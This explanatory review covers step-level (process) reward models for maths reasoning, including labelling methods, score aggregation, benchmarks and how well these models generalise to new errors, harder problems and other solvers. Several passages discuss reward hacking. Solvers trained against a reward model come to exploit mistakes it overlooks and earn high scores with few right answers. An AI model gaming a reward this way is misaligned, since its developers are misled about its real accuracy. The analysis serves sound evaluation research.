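# How well step-level reward models generalise to new reasoning errors and unfamiliar maths

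## What is a step-level reward model, and what would it have to generalise to?

Large language models solve maths problems by writing out their reasoning in steps, and they make mistakes along the way. A reward model is a second model that scores these solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution one score, while a step-level reward model, also called a process reward model (PRM), scores every step. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several solutions, to guide the solver (the model that writes the solutions) partway through a solution, and to train it.

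A PRM learns from solutions whose steps are labelled right or wrong. It then has to judge work from new solvers, on harder problems, with mistakes that its training data never contained. It generalises if it still catches those mistakes. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) tried to improve generalisation in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* by using a second model to generate new mistakes for the PRM to learn from.

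### One solution, two kinds of score

Take the problem "find all real x with x(x − 3) = 2x", and suppose a solver writes:

1. Expand the left side: x² − 3x = 2x.
2. Add 3x to both sides: x² = 5x.
3. Divide both sides by x: x = 5.
4. So the only solution is x = 5.

Step 3 is wrong because dividing by x loses the solution x = 0. An ORM might give the whole answer 0.70, while a PRM that works well might give the four steps 0.98, 0.97, 0.08 and 0.15. These scores are invented. Even if the ORM's score were low, a reader couldn't tell from it which step was wrong.

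If the question instead asked for the largest real x, the same four steps, including the bad division, would end in the right answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) usually labelled solutions for their ORM by checking the final answer, and they noted that this misgrades such solutions. Their OpenAI paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, is behind much of the later research. Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians read solutions with correct final answers. The mathematicians found wrong steps in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, which contains Olympiad-level problems.

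Step 4 of the example is hard to label because it follows from step 3 but is false. Researchers handle steps after the first error in different ways. Lightman and colleagues' annotators stopped at the first wrong step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the whole solution up to each step, so everything after the first error is also wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the problem by asking only for the position of the first error. This choice determines what some published scores mean.

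### Where the labels come from

The best-known source of human labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with their paper. It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition-style problems. A single solver, fine-tuned from GPT-4, wrote all the solutions. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that are valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. For most of the collection, the team showed annotators solutions that the current PRM rated highly despite their wrong final answers, and retrained the PRM between rounds. PRM800K is therefore weighted towards convincing mistakes, all made by one solver on competition-style problems.

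Human labels are expensive, and most large collections avoid them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. They cut a solution off after step t, let a language model finish it N times, and count:

label of step t = (continuations from step t that reach the right answer) ÷ N

This is a Monte Carlo label. With N = 8 in the example above, perhaps seven of the eight continuations from step 2 reach both solutions, so step 2 gets 7/8 = 0.875. From step 3, seven continuations end with only x = 5 and one recovers the missing solution, x = 0, so step 3 gets 1/8 = 0.125.

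A step's soft label is the fraction of continuations from it that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, so a single continuation that repairs a faulty step is enough to label that step correct. Math-Shepherd's PRM learned from hard labels, with eight continuations per step, on about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, and hard labels from a larger model with four continuations per step matched the human labels 86% of the time. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates that the labels can err in both directions, because a continuation may recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a correct one.

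Running eight continuations from every step takes a lot of computing. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this by using a binary search to find the first error. If no continuation from the middle step succeeds, the first error is probably in the first half, so the search continues there.

Human and Monte Carlo labels measure different things. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, distinguishes a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of eventually getting the right answer. In the "largest x" version of the problem, step 3 is wrong, but its Monte Carlo label could easily be 1.

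### From step scores to a decision

The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N, in which the solver writes N complete solutions and the PRM picks one. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and their PRM's pick was right on 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. Wang and colleagues describe a Hungarian exam question on which their ORM scored a wrong solution higher (0.84) than one with the right answer (0.73). Their PRM's scores for the wrong solution dropped to 0.53 at the second step and 0.38 further on, while every step they list from the other solution scored at least 0.85.

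To pick a winner, somebody has to turn many step scores into one. Taking the minimum makes a solution as good as its worst step. The product treats the scores as probabilities and gives the chance that every step is right, which counts against long solutions. Its length-corrected cousin is the geometric mean. Some researchers simply take the score of the last step. Suppose solution A has three steps and solution B has six, with these invented scores:

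| Rule | A: 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 | B: 0.85 six times | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.85 | B |
| Product | 0.54 | 0.38 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.82 | 0.85 | B |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |

In practice, the rule for combining step scores often changes which solution is chosen but has little effect on accuracy. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) ran a Qwen PRM over fixed pools of 32 solutions and compared the product with the geometric mean. The two rules chose different solutions on 121 of 500 GSM8K questions and 216 of 500 MATH questions. In most of these disagreements, both chosen solutions had the right answer. Each rule was right on 447 GSM8K questions, and on MATH the product was right on 372 and the geometric mean on 369. Lightman and colleagues likewise found little difference, with 78.2% accuracy for the product and 77.6% for the minimum.

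The appropriate rule for combining step scores depends on how the steps were labelled. A Monte Carlo score already estimates the chance of reaching the correct final answer, so multiplying several of them counts that chance repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a language model judge. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) likewise uses the last step's score for Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and the minimum for Qwen's, which locates the first error.

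Guided search uses the PRM earlier, while the solution is still being generated. The solver proposes several versions of the next step, the PRM scores them, and the solver continues from the highest-scoring one. Juneja and colleagues allowed up to five samples per step. A mistaken score does more harm here than in best-of-N, because if a good step scores badly, the search loses it and everything that would have followed from it.

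PRM scores can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where training shifts the solver towards whatever earns a high score. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a reward after each step, which raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The same model reached 81.8% and 31.3% when trained with a single ORM reward at the end of each solution.

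### How researchers measure a PRM

One can judge a PRM by how much it helps a solver, as in the results above, or by whether it finds mistakes. The standard test of finding mistakes is ProcessBench: 3,400 solutions by twelve solvers, in which experts marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. The PRM has to name that step or report that there is none. Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which it names exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions that it passes without complaint. Then

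first-error F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A PRM that never flags an error has b = 100% and a = 0, so it scores zero. A Qwen model that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on PRM800K passed 86.1% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 29.8% of the errors. Its F1 there is 44.3, whereas the plain average is 58.

Other papers report step recall, the share of wrong steps that the model flags. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) computes separate recalls for wrong and right steps, and counts every step after the first error as wrong. Under this rule, steps 3 and 4 in the four-step example are both wrong, so a PRM that flags only step 3 and a PRM that flags only step 4 both have a wrong-step recall of one half. On first-error accuracy, the PRM that flags step 3 scores 1 and the other scores 0. Their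 recalls would also be 1 and 0 if the benchmark counted only step 3 as wrong.

Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared directly, even when both are called F1. Ordinary F1, which Juneja and colleagues report on part of PRM800K, combines recall with precision, the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong. *MPBench* (2025) treats finding the first error and finding all errors as separate tasks. PRMBench, a collection of 6,216 problems sorted by kind of flaw, uses its own measure, PRMScore, which *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes as a combination of the F1 for right steps and the F1 for wrong ones. PRMBench marks only the erroneous steps themselves as wrong, so PRMScore would have penalised Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' models for following instructions. They used first-error accuracy instead.

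### Five ways to leave the training data

Researchers call anything unlike the training data out-of-distribution, but the term is too broad. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. The problems may be new, as when a PRM trained only on GSM8K and MATH is tested on Olympiad questions, or the steps may be new because a different solver wrote them. In the paper's example, a puzzle about sums of pairs of numbers, GPT-4o analyses and calculates, a large Qwen model sets up equations, and a small Qwen model lists cases and gets it wrong.

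A familiar solver on a familiar problem can still make a new type of error. For example, a dataset full of arithmetic slips may contain no case of dividing by an expression that could be zero. A solution's style or length can also change while its mathematics stays the same, in which case the score should not change. *Reward Under Attack* tests this separately from whether the score falls when the logic breaks. Finally, if a solver has trained against the PRM itself, its mistakes are no longer a random sample, because training favours those the PRM scores highly.

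A good result on one of these shifts is weak evidence about the others. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, where the solutions it picked were right 72.9% of the time, against 61.3% for majority voting. The PRM did well on new problems, but the same solver wrote the solutions, so the result doesn't show how the PRM would handle mistakes made by other solvers.

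One PRM can be better than another at helping a solver but worse at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on different labels and used each to pick the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on their own Monte Carlo labels scored slightly higher than the one trained on PRM800K's human labels, 65.9% to 64.9%. On ProcessBench, its first-error F1 was much lower, at 40.1 against 56.5. The one-point lead is weak evidence of a difference, but the sixteen-point gap is much stronger. Best-of-N counts any pick with the right answer as correct, so a PRM isn't penalised for accepting bad reasoning that ends in the right answer.

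A model that finds some kinds of error won't necessarily find others. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small model on PRM800K to write out its reasoning and then label each step. Its ProcessBench score rose from 74.3 to 83.0, but its first-error accuracy on PRMBench, which tests for subtler errors, rose only from 42.5 to 43.3. PRMBench itself may partly explain the small gain, since the much stronger Claude Fable 5.1 reached only 48.6 on the same measure.

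Training a solver against the PRM is probably the harshest of the five. If a PRM overlooks a mistake that occurs in one solution out of a thousand, nobody would notice on an ordinary benchmark. In reinforcement learning, that mistake earns full reward every time it appears, so training makes it more frequent. Math-Shepherd reports a mild sign that a PRM can become less useful after such training. Before reinforcement learning, picking solutions by PRM score beat majority voting on MATH, 37.3% to 35.1%. Afterwards it lost on the same problems, 41.1% to 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger solver. This is not reward hacking, where the score rises but true accuracy does not, because the solver had improved.

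## Which kinds of error do step-level reward models miss?

ProcessBench marks where a solution first goes wrong, but not the type of error. To find out which types a PRM misses, researchers usually have a language model insert a particular type of error into a correct solution, then check whether the PRM flags it.

### Planted flaws, type by type

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include one of eight types of flaw, with about 750 items per type. As a control, they added 165 correct solutions that take a different route to the answer. The average item has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

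The table below gives an invented example of each type, all for the equation x(x − 3) = 2x, whose solutions are 0 and 5. The scores are PRMScores from 2025 for human volunteers and for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM, the best open PRM that Song and colleagues tested. The last column shows the share of wrong steps that the Qwen PRM flagged.

| Type of flaw | Example | People | Qwen 72B | Wrong steps flagged |
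|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Expands x(x − 3) again after already using the result | 80.2 | 50.4 | 5.4% |
| Circular logic | Assumes x = 5, checks that 5 × 2 = 2 × 5, and concludes that x = 5 | 81.7 | 58.8 | 22.8% |
| Missing condition | Divides both sides by x without considering x = 0 | 81.6 | 60.3 | 24.1% |
| Subtle alteration | Writes x(x − 5) = 0, then "x = 0 or x = −5" | 82.1 | 71.2 | 44.3% |
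| False statement | States that every quadratic equation has exactly one solution | 84.8 | 73.7 | 50.6% |
| Contradiction | Derives x² = 5x, then continues from x² = 3x | 85.0 | 71.1 | 54.5% |
| Rule from another domain | Says that x(x − 5) = 0 need not make either factor zero, which is true of matrices | 81.3 | 72.2 | 58.7% |
| Overconfident falsehood | "Without any doubt, 5 is the only solution" | 86.1 | 78.6 | 64.1% |
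| None (control) | Uses the quadratic formula instead of factorising | 96.2 | 99.4 | – |

Overall, the volunteers scored 83.8 and the Qwen PRM 68.2. The best general-purpose models of the time, o1-mini and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, both scored 68.8.

PRMScore can make poor error detection look better than it is, because half of the score is the F1 on correct steps, and most steps are correct. In the redundancy items, about two steps in fifteen are redundant. A PRM that accepted every step would get an F1 of about 93 on the correct steps and 0 on the redundant ones, for a PRMScore of about 46. The Qwen PRM scored only slightly higher, at 50.4.

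Missing redundant steps isn't obviously a failure, though. One of Song and colleagues' examples converts Italian lire to dollars, and its flaw is that it calculates 1.50 ÷ 1200 twice. Repeating a calculation to check it is not a mathematical error, and PRM800K labels such steps neutral rather than wrong. A PRM that learned to judge correctness should probably accept the repeat. ReasonEval-7B, which scores redundancy separately from validity, did best of the open PRMs on these items but flagged only a quarter of the redundant steps.

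Some of the circular solutions are debatable too. In one example, the problem gives x² − x − 1 = 0 and asks for x³ − 2x + 1. The flawed solution assumes the answer is 2 and then confirms it by replacing x² with x + 1, as a direct proof would.

Missing conditions are a more serious problem. The Qwen PRM flagged only 24.1% of the steps that left one out. General-purpose models also did poorly, with GPT-4o flagging 34.7% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 45.7%. A likely reason is that these steps may contain no false statement, so the model has to detect the omission itself.

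This weakness varies by subject. Song and colleagues built similar collections for physics, chemistry and biology, where the same Qwen PRM scored between 72.9 and 75.5 on missing conditions, compared with 60.3 in maths. Either the omissions were easier to spot in those subjects, or GPT-4o did something different when asked to leave out a condition.

The newest PRMBench results, from October 2026, are first-error accuracies, not PRMScores. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 48.6, Claude Opus 5 scored 47.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.1. Their own model, with only four billion parameters, scored 47.4. Because such different models have such similar scores, some of the remaining misses may come from the labels. About 12% of the benchmark's items test for redundancy, and the step labelled as an error in these items can be a true statement,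 but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked the models to identify correct and incorrect steps. This mismatch could explain part of the shortfall, but nowhere near all of it.

Here too, PRMs that differed widely at finding errors were almost equally good at picking solutions. Song and colleagues had 13 PRMs choose the best of eight solutions on four benchmarks. The PRMs' average accuracy ranged only from 82.6% to 84.4%, although their PRMScores, which measure error detection, ranged from 47.0 to 68.2. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMScore but ranked third at picking solutions.

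### Errors near the start of a solution

*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the purpose of the faulty step, which can be to restate the problem, split it into parts, gather relevant facts, deduce something, check earlier work, or combine results. It defines 20 types of error within these six patterns. GPT-4o planted the errors in correct solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rejected about 7% of the results because the error looked implausible or was of the wrong type. That left 2,995 flawed solutions.

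Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM did best of the six PRMs that Li and colleagues tested, with a PRMScore of 68.0. It scored close to 80 on errors in combining results, but below 60 on errors in splitting up the problem. Almost every model was weaker on errors in restating the problem, splitting it up and gathering information than on errors in the other three reasoning patterns. Li and colleagues blame the training data, which they think contains too much deduction and too little of everything else.

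The position of the error could also explain this result. The three patterns with the weakest results are the ones where the first error comes earliest, on average at step 1.5 in the restating items, 3.0 in the splitting items and 3.1 in the gathering items. In the other three groups, the average is between steps 5.4 and 7.2. Song and colleagues' results on PRMBench also fit this explanation, since Math-Shepherd's PRM and ReasonEval-7B got better at flagging errors the later they occurred. Separating the two explanations would require a test with the same type of error at different positions, which neither benchmark includes.

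PRMs also tend to flag early errors late. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the second step plans how to solve a differential equation but omits substituting a known point to find the constant C. The PRM accepted this plan and didn't flag an error until step 5, where the missing constant had led to a wrong conclusion. Across the benchmark, the steps that the Qwen PRM flagged came later than the true errors. This delay matters most in guided search, because the solver has already built several steps on the mistake by the time the PRM flags it. Math-Shepherd's PRM, by contrast, often flagged correct steps near the start.

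### A leaning towards "correct" or "wrong"

Whether a PRM misses an error can also depend on how readily it accepts steps as correct. In Li and colleagues' tests, the Qwen PRM accepted 90.8% of right steps but flagged only 42.9% of wrong ones. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM did the reverse, accepting 22.7% of right steps and flagging 93.0% of wrong ones. Like the Qwen PRM, general-purpose models leaned towards accepting steps, but less strongly; o3-mini, for example, accepted 82.6% of right steps and flagged 69.0% of wrong ones.

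The Skywork result needs some caution because Song and colleagues' paper contains two incompatible sets of results for this PRM. In one, the PRM accepts 88.5% of correct steps and flags 42.7% of wrong ones, for a PRMScore of 65.1. In the other, it accepts 30.1% of correct steps and flags 79.7% of wrong ones, for a PRMScore of 36.2. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it could come from a change in the threshold, which is the score chosen as the cutoff below which a step counts as wrong.

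Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so even a correct step on a hard problem may score below 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 would then mark many correct steps as wrong. Li and colleagues used Song and colleagues' evaluation software, so their Skywork figures may have the same problem. The Qwen PRM's bias is harder to dismiss, because its score is meant to measure whether a step is correct.

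### Changing one thing at a time

GPT-4o may rewrite several steps when it inserts an error, so it is hard to tell which change affected the PRM's score. *Reward Under Attack* makes narrower edits to ProcessBench solutions or their questions and compares the scores before and after. Four of the eight edits do not change the mathematics, and the other four are meant to lower the score. The table shows the mean change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two seven-billion-parameter PRMs.

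| Edit | What changes | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Compute the sum" becomes "add together" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | A step spells out what it is doing | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | A step drops unneeded words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering | Clauses within a step swap places | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapped question | A solution about walking to work follows a question about ropes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
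| Changed numbers | The question now has 8 miles, but the solution still uses 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Injected assumption | A step adds "assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removed question | The PRM sees only the solution | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely moves either score. The edits that should matter have very uneven effects, and the two PRMs disagree about which ones are serious.

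The table's swapped-question row conflicts with the paper's main text. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises a mismatched question, with most scores dropping by around 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly does not. In the table, Qwen has the larger average drop. Skywork's mean change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of solutions could have dropped by 0.8 or more. It is therefore unclear which PRM is better at detecting a mismatched question.

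Some small drops in score are also easier to defend than the paper suggests. Skywork's PRM estimates a solution's chance of success, and a pointless assumption doesn't change that chance if the solution still reaches the right answer. A drop of only 0.15 may therefore be reasonable. It is also unclear what a PRM should do when the question is missing, because the steps themselves may all be fine.

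### Are PRMs just "fluency detectors"?

*Reward Under Attack* concludes that current PRMs detect fluent writing instead of verifying reasoning. In its analysis of the edits, the paper says only that the results "could indicate" this, but the lay summary published with it at ICML 2026 presents it as a general description of current PRMs. The edits alone don't support the claim, which also draws on experiments in which solvers trained against the PRMs earned high scores with few right answers.

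The changed-numbers edit is the clearest counterexample. It changes only the question, so the solution is exactly as fluent as before, yet the Qwen PRM's score falls by 0.85. The model must be comparing the solution with the question in some way. Its score falls nearly as much when an assumption is injected, although the added sentence is fluent.

The comparison may still be crude. A swapped question usually has the wrong numbers as well as the wrong people and objects, so a PRM that understood the problem should lower its score at least as much. The Qwen PRM's average drop was less than half as large. Perhaps it checks numbers when the question and solution seem related, and behaves less predictably when they don't. Its response to injected assumptions is also inconsistent, since the paper describes a cluster of solutions whose scores hardly moved. If every solution had either lost its whole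 score or kept it, a mean change of −0.78 would imply that about a fifth kept their scores.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that reward models mainly score solutions on their consistency. They removed or altered parts of the input and measured how much the score changed. With a small Skywork PRM, removing the question had the least effect, swapping it for another had a moderate effect, and changing its numbers had the most. The Qwen PRM's average score drops followed the same order.

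In their best-of-eight tests, a Llama solver with one billion parameters averaged 24.8% across four maths benchmarks without any selection. When a Llama-based PRM with eight billion parameters picked from eight solutions, accuracy rose to 33.0%. With the question deleted, accuracy was still 31.1%, so about three quarters of the PRM's benefit remained. With another problem's question attached, accuracy fell to 23.2%, slightly worse than with no selection.

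The PRM therefore uses the question when there is one. It may still work without it because solutions tend to repeat the important facts. For example, a reader could guess most of the problem from "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back". The second half of the paper's title also goes further than its evidence. The edits show what the score depends on, but none of them puts a mistake into the reasoning itself, so they don't show which errors the PRM would catch.

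If PRMs mainly check consistency, they should catch contradictions but tend to miss mistakes that the rest of the solution follows faithfully. The second prediction fits well with errors such as dividing by x without considering zero, which leads smoothly to a single answer, or misreading the problem at step 1 and then reasoning perfectly from there. The first fits less well, since the large Qwen PRM flagged 54.5% of contradictory steps on PRMBench, compared with 64.1% of overconfident falsehoods.

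### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Much of this evidence depends on mistakes that a language model was asked to make, and some of them look nothing like a solver's own. One PRMBench problem is to find a product of four cosines. The solution correctly reduces it to a product of sines, and then the planted error begins with a formula for the *sum* of two sines. Six steps later there is a comment that this doesn't help, and the solution ends with a note that "the mistake didn't change the value of x". A solver that had made this mistake itself would be unlikely to mention it. Math-Shepherd's PRM still gave the first seven steps of the planted error scores between 64 and 79 out of 100.

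The labels in this item are questionable too. The benchmark marks steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but the formula in step 9 is a true identity and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly, so these steps are irrelevant rather than false. The first false calculation is in step 12. A PRM that flagged step 12 but nothing before it would count as having missed the first error.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected proofs in which Claude models had made mistakes while trying to succeed. The most common fault was an unjustified assumption, at 21.3% of the failed proofs before filtering. Invalid bounds in inequalities came next among the mathematical faults, at 11.3%. These shares are rough, because an AI judge reread 30 steps from each of these two groups and found 13 in each to be sound. Models also tend to make different mistakes in proofs than in problems with a short answer. Even so, unjustified assumptions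 are much closer to PRMBench's missing conditions, which PRMs rarely flag, than to its overconfident falsehoods, which PRMs flag most often.

PRMBench contains nearly equal numbers of each type of planted flaw, but solvers make some mistakes more often than others. A PRM's average on the benchmark can therefore be far from the share of errors it would catch in use. The large Qwen PRM flagged 38.7% of wrong steps across the whole benchmark, but only 24.1% of those with missing conditions. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a solver whose typical mistake is to forget a condition.

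## How do they fare on harder problems and on solutions by other models?

The first test on unfamiliar problems went fairly well. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two American maths competitions. The exams came out after the team assembled its pre-training data, so the data could not have included the questions. The solver generated 100 solutions to each question, and the PRM, the ORM or a majority vote chose the answer.

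| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but the rows add up to 234. The PRM beat the majority vote by about 27 questions, and about 17 of those were AMC questions, which most resemble the competition problems in PRM800K. On the 150 AP questions, it led by only about ten. The ORM did worse than the majority vote on all three AP exams.

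Lightman and colleagues concluded that their PRM could tolerate "a modest amount of distribution shift". The shift was indeed modest, since the questions were new and two of the subjects weren't maths, but everything was at high-school level and the solver was familiar.

### From school problems to olympiads

ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, is a much broader test, with problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. It includes 400 solutions for GSM8K and 1,000 for each of the others, half with the right final answer and half without. The solutions came from twelve open Qwen and Llama models that divided their work into steps very differently, so a language model re-split every solution into steps of similar size.

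Three annotators with doctoral-level maths then looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the team kept the solution only if three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation. Disagreement was more common on harder problems, so the benchmark probably excludes some of the subtlest mistakes.

The table shows first-error F1 for three PRMs and two general-purpose models. Zheng and colleagues simply prompted the general-purpose models to find the first error. Models used this way are called critics, and they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

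| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork 7B PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

All the models do worse as the problems get harder, but by very different amounts. Between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, o1-mini lost 11 points, the PRM800K model 24 and Skywork's PRM 50. A weaker starting model is unlikely to explain Skywork's 50-point drop, because both PRMs started from Qwen's maths models and Skywork's did slightly better on GSM8K's school problems.

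Skywork's PRM also missed more of the errors and rejected more of the sound solutions on harder problems. It located 61.8% of the errors in GSM8K solutions but only 17.9% of those in OlympiadBench solutions, and the share of sound solutions it passed fell from 82.9% to 31.9%.

Part of that fall is due to longer solutions. To pass a sound solution, a PRM has to accept every step, and sound solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. If Skywork's PRM had accepted each step on OlympiadBench as often as on GSM8K, independently of the others, it would have passed about 73% of the sound solutions there, but it actually passed less than half that percentage.

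The threshold doesn't explain the low scores either. Zheng and colleagues had chosen it on GSM8K, but picking the best threshold for each collection raised Skywork's F1 only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH.

Zheng and colleagues suspect the training labels are to blame. A Monte Carlo label depends on the solver that produced the continuations, so it may not suit another solver's steps. Monte Carlo labelling also relies on correct final answers as evidence of correct steps, and this evidence is less reliable on harder problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, errors are rare on GSM8K but occur in 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and about half on Omni-MATH.

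The second reason probably explains less than the first. Math-Shepherd's PRM trained only on GSM8K and MATH problems, where flawed routes to the right answer are less common. The PRMs also raised more false alarms on olympiad problems, as one would expect if they predict success rather than correctness. Labels that rewarded bad steps should instead have made them too lenient.

### Scoring a stronger solver

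ProcessBench changes the problems and the solvers together, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the problem sets fixed and changed the solver in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. They trained a PRM on about 260,000 solutions by a weak Mistral model, then used it to pick from 64 solutions by either that model or a stronger DeepSeek model.

Their labels are a variant of Monte Carlo labels. Each continuation from a step gets r = 1 if it reaches the right answer and r = 0 if it doesn't, and then:

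label = (1/η) × ln(average of e^(ηr))

When η is close to zero, this is the ordinary soft label, and when η is very large it approaches the hard label. With η = 2, the value used for the Mistral data, a step gets 0.48 instead of 0.25 if 4 of its 16 continuations succeed, so a promising but difficult step loses less credit.

| Solver | Problems | One solution | PRM's pick of 64 | Share of failures removed |
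|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (familiar) | GSM8K | 78.1% | 89.5% | 52% |
| DeepSeek (unfamiliar) | GSM8K | 88.2% | 90.7% | 21% |
| Mistral (familiar) | MATH | 29.4% | 41.3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek (unfamiliar) | MATH | 51.0% | 57.0% | 12% |

The PRM helped the unfamiliar solver less than the familiar one. On MATH, the gain fell from 11.9 points to 6.0. Some of that drop is because a better solver leaves less to fix, so the last column, calculated from the paper's accuracies, is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the MATH results are fairly close. Even this column may understate how well the PRM transfers, because the problems that a stronger solver gets wrong are harder, and some may have no correct solution among the 64.

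An ORM trained on the same solver's work transferred less well. When it picked from the DeepSeek solutions to GSM8K, its choice was right 89.1% of the time from 8 candidates and 88.1% from 64, no better than taking a single solution.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the weak solver's limits. Suppose a correct substitution leaves a difficult integral. The weak solver might finish it once in 16 tries and a stronger one 12 times. Because the label is based on the weak solver's failures, the PRM learns to give a low score to a step from which the stronger solver would usually succeed. Human labels don't have this problem because they record whether the step itself is correct.

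In another test, a PRM trained on solutions by an earlier DeepSeek model chose among solutions by a much stronger model, which scored 66.2% on MATH unaided. Accuracy rose to 69.1% with four solutions to choose from and 70.4% with eight, but was still 70.4% with 64. A perfect judge can only benefit from more choice, so the PRM must have been choosing wrong solutions when right ones were available. The paper calls this reward hacking. But extra solutions didn't help much with the earlier model either (50.8% with four, 53.5% with 64), so the plateau shouldn't be attributed entirely to the change of solver.

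### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 write in another style. Their traces can be very long and contain tentative ideas, expressions of doubt and backtracking. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench, a collection of such traces in which people marked the errors.

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two PRMs on equal numbers of right and wrong steps from DeltaBench, showing each model only the reasoning up to that step. They repeated the test on steps from PRM800K's test set, which has shorter solutions.

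| PRM | Steps from | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's | PRM800K | 55.2% | 44.8% |
| Math-Shepherd's | DeltaBench | 7.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 7B trained on PRM800K | PRM800K | 74.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen 7B trained on PRM800K | DeltaBench | 90.1% | 26.8% |

The two models fail in opposite ways. Math-Shepherd's PRM called almost everything wrong, so its 98.8% is weak evidence that it can find mistakes. In guided search, it would reject nearly every step the solver proposed, good or bad. The PRM800K model called almost everything right, and would let through about three mistakes in four. The average of the two recalls was 53.3% for Math-Shepherd's PRM and 58.5% for the PRM800K model, compared with 50% for guessing.

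The training labels may explain the direction of each failure, though nobody has tested this. Math-Shepherd's PRM predicts whether a fairly weak solver would succeed from a given point, and such a solver would usually fail from halfway through a long trace on a hard problem. The PRM800K model learned from human judgements, and Zheng and colleagues, who trained it, counted neutral steps as correct. Long traces contain many tentative remarks that are neither wrong nor very useful, so a model trained this way might well accept them along with the real errors.

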